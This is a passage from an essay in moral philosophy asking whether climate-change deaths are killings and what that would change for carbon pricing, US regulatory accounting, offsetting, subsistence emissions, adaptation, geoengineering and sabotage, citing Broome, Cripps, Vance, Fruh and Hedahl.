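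The omission experiments suggest that the third group would blame the owners least, though only by a modest amount, since the facts are the same. "Negligence" might also reduce blame, because it suggests that the owners hadn't noticed the risk. The effect of "mass killing" is harder to guess. It presents the owners as the cause of the deaths, which should increase blame, but some readers might think the phrase unfair to people who only wanted to sell electricity, and take the owners' side. The studies above don't show which reaction is more common.

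A second version could test whether the owners' attitude matters by having them say they don't care who dies. Knobe's results suggest most people would then call the harm intentional, and perhaps the killing too. If people judged the owners who hope the forecast is wrong in much the same way, they would be agreeing with Malm that knowledge is enough.

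## What the classification changes in climate policy

Even if "killing" is the right word for climate deaths, a government that accepted this would still have to decide how much coal to allow, how much to spend on sea walls and how to treat a protester who damages a pipeline. The choice of word would heavily affect some of these decisions and leave others unchanged.

### Deaths against dollars

Governments routinely put a price on deaths because budgets for things like road safety are limited. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $117 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.7 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used roughly that figure, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues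 Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*.

At that price, the coal plant's 100 deaths come to $1.17 billion. If the plant were worth $500 million to its owners and customers after the costs of construction, fuel and wages, an analyst comparing the two numbers would advise against it. If it were worth $2 billion, the same analyst would approve it, because the gains would exceed the losses by $830 million.

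Many people would refuse in both cases, and in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome (2012) explains why. He distinguishes the duty of goodness, which is to make the world better, from duties of justice, which we owe to particular people as a matter of right. A surgeon who kills a healthy visitor and gives her organs to five dying patients saves four more lives than she takes, but she acts wrongly because she breaches a duty to the visitor. Telling her to weigh the visitor's death against the lives saved wouldn't help, since the five lives would still outweigh the one.

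The plant's owners could object that the surgeon uses the visitor's body, whereas the deaths from their emissions are only a side effect. Philippa Foot described a case closer to theirs, in which a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the fumes will kill a patient in another room who can't be moved. Foot thought it obvious that the hospital may not make the gas. If emitting is killing in this sense, showing that the plant is worth $2 billion isn't enough to justify running it.

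A rule against killing can't forbid everything that raises the death toll, or nobody could build a road. But the value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce risks to themselves, and like Frick's vaccine case, it doesn't justify endangering people who gain nothing from the risk. Most people who accept the rule also allow exceptions when the stakes are enormous. Few of them would insist on closing every coal plant tomorrow, because that might starve millions.

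Broome thinks that governments, like the surgeon, owe duties of justice, but that a policy which helps and hurts millions of people over centuries also requires some form of cost-benefit analysis. He also thinks the non-identity problem largely excuses a whole generation from injustice towards people born 150 years from now, though it doesn't excuse making the future worse. That excuse doesn't cover the many future victims who are already alive. So the word "killing" changes the answer for the plant's owners and for a government that licenses the deaths of living people, but a government would have to weigh costs and benefits for the distant future anyway.

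### What US agencies count in 2026

Until 2025, US agencies could price climate harm with the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the damage from one extra ton of carbon dioxide (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*). The Biden-era figure was $190 a ton (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

That figure gives deaths much less weight than the calculation above. By Bressler's central estimate, it takes about 443,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide to cause 100 deaths. At $190 a tonne, the harm comes to $84 million, about a fourteenth of $1.17 billion, and that includes other damage such as ruined crops and flooded houses. Much of the gap probably comes from discounting, which gives future losses less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in 2100 valued at $11.7 million counts as only $1.3 million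 today. Economists also commonly put a lower value on deaths in poorer countries. Someone who thinks the plant's owners are killers will find both adjustments odd, because killing someone is no less wrong when the victim dies decades later or lives in a poorer country.

The White House withdrew the $190 figure in May 2025. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the office that reviews federal regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that they would need to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Unless the law required otherwise, they were to consider only effects inside the United States. Even agencies that courts require to count emissions in tonnes were not to convert the tonnes into dollars. Clark's reason was uncertainty, including about future population growth, new technology and whether human emissions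 are changing the climate at all.

The choice of method decides whether the coal plant goes ahead.

| How the deaths count | Cost of the climate harm | Plant worth $500 million | Plant worth $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.7 million each, without discounting | $1.17 billion | Don't open | Open |
| $190 a tonne, the Biden-era figure | $84 million, including other damage | Open | Open |
| No money value, the policy in 2026 | $0 | Open | Open |
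| A rule against killing | No price applies | Don't open | Don't open |

The table leaves out deaths from the plant's soot, and there can be many. The EPA has also stopped putting a dollar value on those deaths. ABC News (2026) reported that in January 2026 the agency said estimates of the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone were too uncertain to express in dollars. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin told critics the agency would still consider lives saved. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" (Newsday).

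Uncertainty about a harm is a weak reason to leave it out of a cost-benefit analysis, because omitting it counts it as zero. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, add that companies' costs are uncertain too. In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA spent six lines on that uncertainty and still gave dollar figures for the costs. Hubbell used to lead the EPA group that estimated the dollar value of benefits, so he is defending his own former work, but EPA did treat uncertainty as a reason to omit dollar figures for benefits and not for costs.

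The new accounting has accompanied the year's largest climate decisions. In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles and its endangerment finding, the formal determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Officials said this would save Americans over $1.3 trillion. In *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, McDonald (2026) points out that the total omits every benefit of the limits, and that by one of EPA's own calculations the repeal could cost billions.

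On 14 September EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 limits on emissions from power plants, claiming savings of up to $310 billion. It also proposed to scrap the remaining limits, saying they produce "virtually no benefit". The repeal's effective date was 16 November, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*, a review by Congress's auditors.

*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, an analysis by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the finished and proposed rollbacks together will cause 95,000 early deaths from dirty air, not warming, between 2032 and 2050. For the greenhouse gas rollbacks, it estimates that the lost health and climate benefits are more than five times the savings.

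Classifying climate deaths as killings matters to the policy of counting only domestic effects. A government may have some excuse for spending more on saving its own citizens than on saving foreigners, so it might give deaths abroad less weight if it were merely failing to prevent them. It has no such excuse if it is killing people, just as a factory has no excuse for poisoning a river more freely because the people who drink from it live across the border. A utilitarian would object just as strongly to giving deaths abroad no weight at all, without calling them killings.

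### Paying to cancel emissions

Broome thinks that the emissions of well-off people are an injustice, although he admits he can't say exactly which harms are unjust. He bases this view on several features taken together. Our actions cause serious harm, and we do this knowingly, mostly for our own benefit and without compensating anyone. The victims do little harm to us in return, and we could easily avoid harming them. He concludes that each of us should have a carbon footprint of zero unless we make restitution.

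Broome thinks most people can meet this demand for a few hundred dollars a year, though it sounds like the crushing one that Hiller said deontologists face. After cutting the emissions that are easy to avoid, they can offset the rest by removing a tonne of greenhouse gas from the air, or preventing a tonne from entering it, for every tonne they emit. In his 2012 lecture he put the price of offsetting at around $10 a tonne.

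Broome doesn't regard offsetting as compensation, which he thinks would fail. A duty of justice is owed to particular people, and no emitter could find and pay victims scattered across the world and over centuries. Nor does anyone know how much harm a tonne of emissions does, though the economist William Nordhaus calculated that $7.40 invested at 5.5% a year would cover the future harm. An emitter who offsets only has to know how many tonnes to cancel. If she adds nothing to the air on balance, Broome says, she does no harm through climate change and has nothing to compensate for.

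An obvious objection to offsetting emissions is that nobody may kill one person and make up for it by saving another. Cripps (2016) accepts this principle in *On Climate Matters*, noting that we can't justify taking six months of life from one person by giving six months to another. Whether an offset violates the principle depends on how it works. Removing carbon dioxide as fast as one emits it is like dripping poison into a reservoir while filtering out the same amount, which makes nobody's water worse. But if the emitter plants trees that take forty years to grow, the extra warming in the meantime may kill people whom the trees won't save.

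Paying other people to emit less is harder to defend. Cripps imagines someone who wants to hold loud parties on Fridays and pays the students next door to cancel their even louder ones on Saturdays. Their neighbour gets a quieter week but still has a noisy Friday. She also argues that if such offsets are legitimate, it is hard to see why persuasion shouldn't count too. To test this principle, she imagines giving a talk that converts twenty commuters to cycling, then flying to the South of France with a clear conscience. Few people would accept similar reasoning from a murderer who had talked two others out of murder.

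If Broome is right about chaotic weather, even a perfect offset changes who dies, but a prompt and reliable offset leaves everyone facing about the same danger as before.

Offsetting is therefore a fairly good defence against the charge of endangering people, but it is a good defence against the charge of killing them only if the emitter removes the gas herself, in time. At $10 a tonne, the coal plant's owners could offset all 443,000 tonnes for $4.4 million, which would be worth paying under every method in the table above except the 2026 one. But offsets that cheap often don't deliver what the seller promises. If reliable removal cost $600 a tonne, the bill would be $266 million. An analyst who used the full value of a statistical life would still tell the owners to pay, while one who used $190 a tonne would tell them not to. Under a rule against killing, the owners would have to pay or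 not build the plant.

### Cooking and joyriding

In 1993 Henry Shue argued that subsistence emissions, which people need for survival or a decent life, should take priority over luxury emissions. He rejected the idea that the world should cut emissions wherever cutting is cheapest. The cheapest cut may well be to stop a poor family from burning the fuel it needs to cook, because poor people lose so little money.

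If climate deaths are only a failure to help, the family's position is easy to defend, since nobody is obliged to starve to help strangers. If they count as killing, it is harder to defend, because people may not normally kill an innocent person even to save their own lives. Stephen Gardiner and several other philosophers have therefore likened subsistence emissions to self-defence.

Vance (2021), in *Justifying Subsistence Emissions*, uses two cases to argue that the comparison fails. In Knife Attack, someone is about to stab you, and you can survive only by shooting them, which destroys one of their kidneys. In Kidney Harvest, you are dying of kidney failure and the only suitable donor refuses, so you creep into the donor's room at night and take a kidney. In both cases, you will die if you do nothing and the other person loses a kidney if you act, yet only the shooting is permissible.

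The attacker's malice doesn't explain this. Vance adapts a case of Robert Nozick's in which a man falls down a well through no fault of his own and will crush you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. Most people think you may fire. Harming the falling man, like harming the attacker, removes a threat. The kidney donor threatens no one, and a flood victim in Bangladesh doesn't threaten a family cooking dinner in Malawi.

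Vance thinks the closest match to cooking is Toxic Cure, in which you are sealed in a room with a stranger and suddenly fall mortally ill. You can make a medicine that will save you, but it will also release a gas that will kill the stranger. Stealing a kidney is a less close match, because the cook has no use for the victim's body. Vance says it is wrong to make the medicine. By the same reasoning, cooking is wrong if individual emissions do harm.

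Defenders of the cook may reply that the victims emit too, and so might be threats themselves. Vance answers that cooking does nothing to stop the victims' emissions, and that most of the victims have not been born. Defenders may also argue that it matters that everybody emits, but if all your neighbours punched each other, you still wouldn't be entitled to join in. Or they may argue that people who emit have consented to the emissions of others, but consent requires a reasonable alternative, and the alternative to subsistence emissions is death.

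Since almost nobody believes that cooking is wrong, Vance concludes that one person's emissions do no harm, and that luxury emissions must be wrong for some other reason. This is individual denialism again, but cooking can be permissible even if one person's emissions do harm. The stranger in Toxic Cure is certain to die, whereas someone who emits half a tonne a year for 60 years emits 30 tonnes, which by Bressler's central estimate has about a 1 in 150 chance of causing a death. Many people would let you make the medicine if it carried only that much risk for the stranger, especially if he were free to do the same to you. In reply to the argument that subsistence emissions do little harm, Vance cites Nolt's estimate of one or two victims per American, but the average American emits far more than subsistence requires.

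Small risks still add up, and a billion people at that level would cause nearly seven million deaths. That is a strong reason for richer countries to pay for clean stoves and electricity, so that nobody has to put others at risk in order to cook. The reason holds whether or not the people cooking are called killers.

People who are permitted to emit may also owe compensation afterwards. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. He may do this, but he should pay the owner later. Similarly, a well-off family in a cold country has to heat its home but can afford to make up for the emissions, while the family in Malawi usually can't and shouldn't be asked to.

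The label matters more for emissions from leisure, such as joyrides. A carbon tax charges the same for a tonne from a hospital generator as from a speedboat, and a rich man who pays it may drive his speedboat all summer. That is reasonable if his emissions are a harm that money can make up for. If they kill people, paying the government doesn't make them acceptable, any more than paying a fine makes drunk driving acceptable. The state would have to make him remove the carbon dioxide from the air, or limit what he can emit for fun.

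### Sea walls, and paying afterwards

Adaptation protects people from a warmer climate instead of preventing the warming. To a government that sees itself as merely failing to prevent deaths, a sea wall that saves 100 people is as good as an emissions cut that saves 100, and the government should buy whichever is cheaper.

Someone who is doing the killing can't choose so freely between cutting emissions and paying for adaptation, but adaptation can sometimes be a legitimate response. In Cripps's example, the party-giver could also soundproof the walls, which she thinks looks less dubious than paying the students to keep quiet. A poisoner who gives every drinker an antidote in time has killed nobody, but every drinker has to get one. The coal plant's emissions endanger people all over the world, while a sea wall protects one stretch of coast. Even if the plant's owners paid for cool rooms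 in a thousand towns, their emissions could still kill a farmer in a town without one.

The label makes hardly any difference for gas already in the air. Cripps points out that an elderly person who has emitted all her life can't undo the harm her early emissions are doing, so paying for adaptation may be the nearest she can get to undoing it. Nobody can cut emissions retrospectively, but anyone who put people in danger should help to protect them. Unruh's account of letting oneself do harm leads to the same conclusion.

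Compensation is a worse substitute for cutting emissions if climate deaths are killings rather than misfortunes. We let people break a window in an emergency and pay for it later because money can replace a window. Courts do award money for deaths, but no one thinks a company may kill people if it sets aside the damages in advance. A government that regards climate deaths as misfortunes could run a generous relief fund and leave emissions alone. If they are killings, it owes the fund and must also stop causing the deaths.

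Broome has proposed a bargain that looks even worse from this point of view. Because emissions harm people who don't cause them, he argues, the world could in principle cut them without anyone making a sacrifice. Governments would tax carbon, compensate today's taxpayers, and borrow the difference from future generations, who would inherit cleaner air and fewer other goods but be better off overall. In effect, the victims would pay the emitters to stop. Broome admits that this perpetuates an injustice, just as paying someone who hurts you every day to leave you alone doesn't make the hurting fair. He supports it because years of climate negotiations have failed to get any country to accept a sacrifice, and he hopes that governments might later cancel the debt.

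If emissions kill, the payment resembles a ransom, but people pay ransoms when nothing else will free the hostage. The label is a good reason to press for cancelling the debt, but it does little to justify refusing the deal.

### States that defend themselves

In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Climate Change is Unjust War with Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl* (2022), the two philosophers argue that climate change is an unjust war in a fairly literal sense. They ask whether a country could be justified in cooling the planet without anyone else's consent, using the reflective particles that Preston discussed.

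Fruh and Hedahl accept that geoengineering would be an act of war, because it would alter other countries' weather. In just war theory, which concerns when states may fight, almost the only thing that can justify such an act is self-defence against an attack, yet oil companies and governments are not trying to drown anyone. Fruh and Hedahl reply that the threat matters, not the intention. A state that looked after its nuclear weapons very carelessly might give its neighbours a just cause to use force, though it meant them no harm. Fruh and Hedahl also note that over the past 300 years or so thinkers have largely given up the idea that states may go to war to punish, which suggests that war is for removing threats.

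The argument covers only countries that climate change could destroy. These are mainly low-lying island states such as Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Maldives, which could run out of fresh water long before the sea covers them. These states have contributed almost nothing to the warming. Fruh and Hedahl think such a state could meet the traditional conditions for a just war. A legitimate government would be acting as a last resort, after more than 30 years of international failure on climate change, with a reasonable hope of success and without doing harm out of proportion to the threat. Fruh and Hedahl say these conditions may not be met yet but could be soon.

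They acknowledge that warming would be sudden if the cooling stopped, that the scheme could disrupt rainfall in some regions, that other countries might use it as an excuse to go on emitting, and that the oceans would keep growing more acidic. Fruh answers that some countries would be worse off, but that the islanders would otherwise lose their countries altogether.

This answer is convincing when the losers are large emitters. It is much less convincing when they are farmers in Malawi, who have attacked nobody. Here the cooling looks like Toxic Cure, with a state in place of the patient. Defenders can say that wars of self-defence always endanger bystanders, and that just war theory permits this within limits. But Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, and a failed monsoon could threaten hundreds of millions, so proportionality would rule out any scheme with a serious chance of causing one. An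 island state might do better to threaten the cooling than to carry it out, though a threat works only if others believe it.

This argument hardly depends on whether the big emitters are murderers or merely negligent, since a careless threat is enough to justify force. It does require that they do harm rather than just allow it. For example, Tuvalu could not justifiably use force against a rich country that refused to send aid after an earthquake.

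Hedahl thinks the idea of war should also change how citizens of high-emitting countries see themselves. He was on active duty in the US military when the Iraq war began in 2003, and he felt much more complicit in that war, which he thought unjust, than in other injustices. He thinks that if ordinary emitters are like soldiers in an unjust war, they have a stronger duty to help stop the harm and repair the damage. The comparison works better for people who run oil companies than for commuters, who never enlisted and often have no other way to get to work.

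### Damaging property

Most people think you may smash the window of a parked car to save a baby from the heat inside. Some climate activists argue that damaging fossil fuel equipment is the same sort of act. Malm defends such sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* but rules out harming people. He concedes that destroying property is a form of violence, but thinks it differs greatly from violence against someone's body.

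Frances Kamm's intuition about the drowned boy implies that outsiders may impose heavier losses on a killer than on someone who merely let a person die. If the coal plant's owners are killing 100 people, their property rights are a weak objection to stopping them. The objection is stronger if the owners have only failed to help, because wrecking their machines then looks more like robbing a miser.

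But the right to defend others comes with conditions, and sabotage usually fails them. The act has to be likely to prevent the harm. Breaking a car window frees the baby trapped inside, but damaging one coal plant may only lead the grid to buy the same power from another, and a blackout could kill a patient on a ventilator at home. The saboteur must also have no lawful way to stop the harm in time. Finally, the danger must be immediate, and most of the deaths she wants to prevent are decades away. The same requirement would defeat an oil company's plea of necessity. Activists reply that the emissions are happening now and that thirty years of lawful protest have not stopped them. That is their best argument, though lawful politics has closed many coal plants.

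Many activists object to sabotage on practical grounds. Extinction Rebellion says nonviolent movements are about twice as likely to succeed. Malm replies that the campaigns people cite, including those against slavery and apartheid, all involved some violence. Both could be right, since a movement can succeed despite the violence within it.

Some activists add that the survival of humanity is at stake. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, thinks the worst possible outcomes may affect what people are permitted to do to resist climate injustice, though he has reservations about the language of extinction and doesn't assume that extinction is likely. He criticises writers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill for ruling it out too confidently. A small chance of catastrophe would strengthen the case for resisting, but it wouldn't show that a particular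 act of sabotage makes the catastrophe less likely.

The conditions on defence also explain why the phrase "mass killers" doesn't justify attacks on executives. You may use force against a gunman because it stops the shooting. If an oil executive died, the company would appoint another and go on pumping. Violence against the executive would be punishment rather than defence, and private citizens have no right to inflict punishment. People who want to stop the coal plant can take the forecast of 100 deaths to the regulator, the newspapers and the bank financing it. The plant isn't built yet, so any of the three could still prevent all of the deaths.
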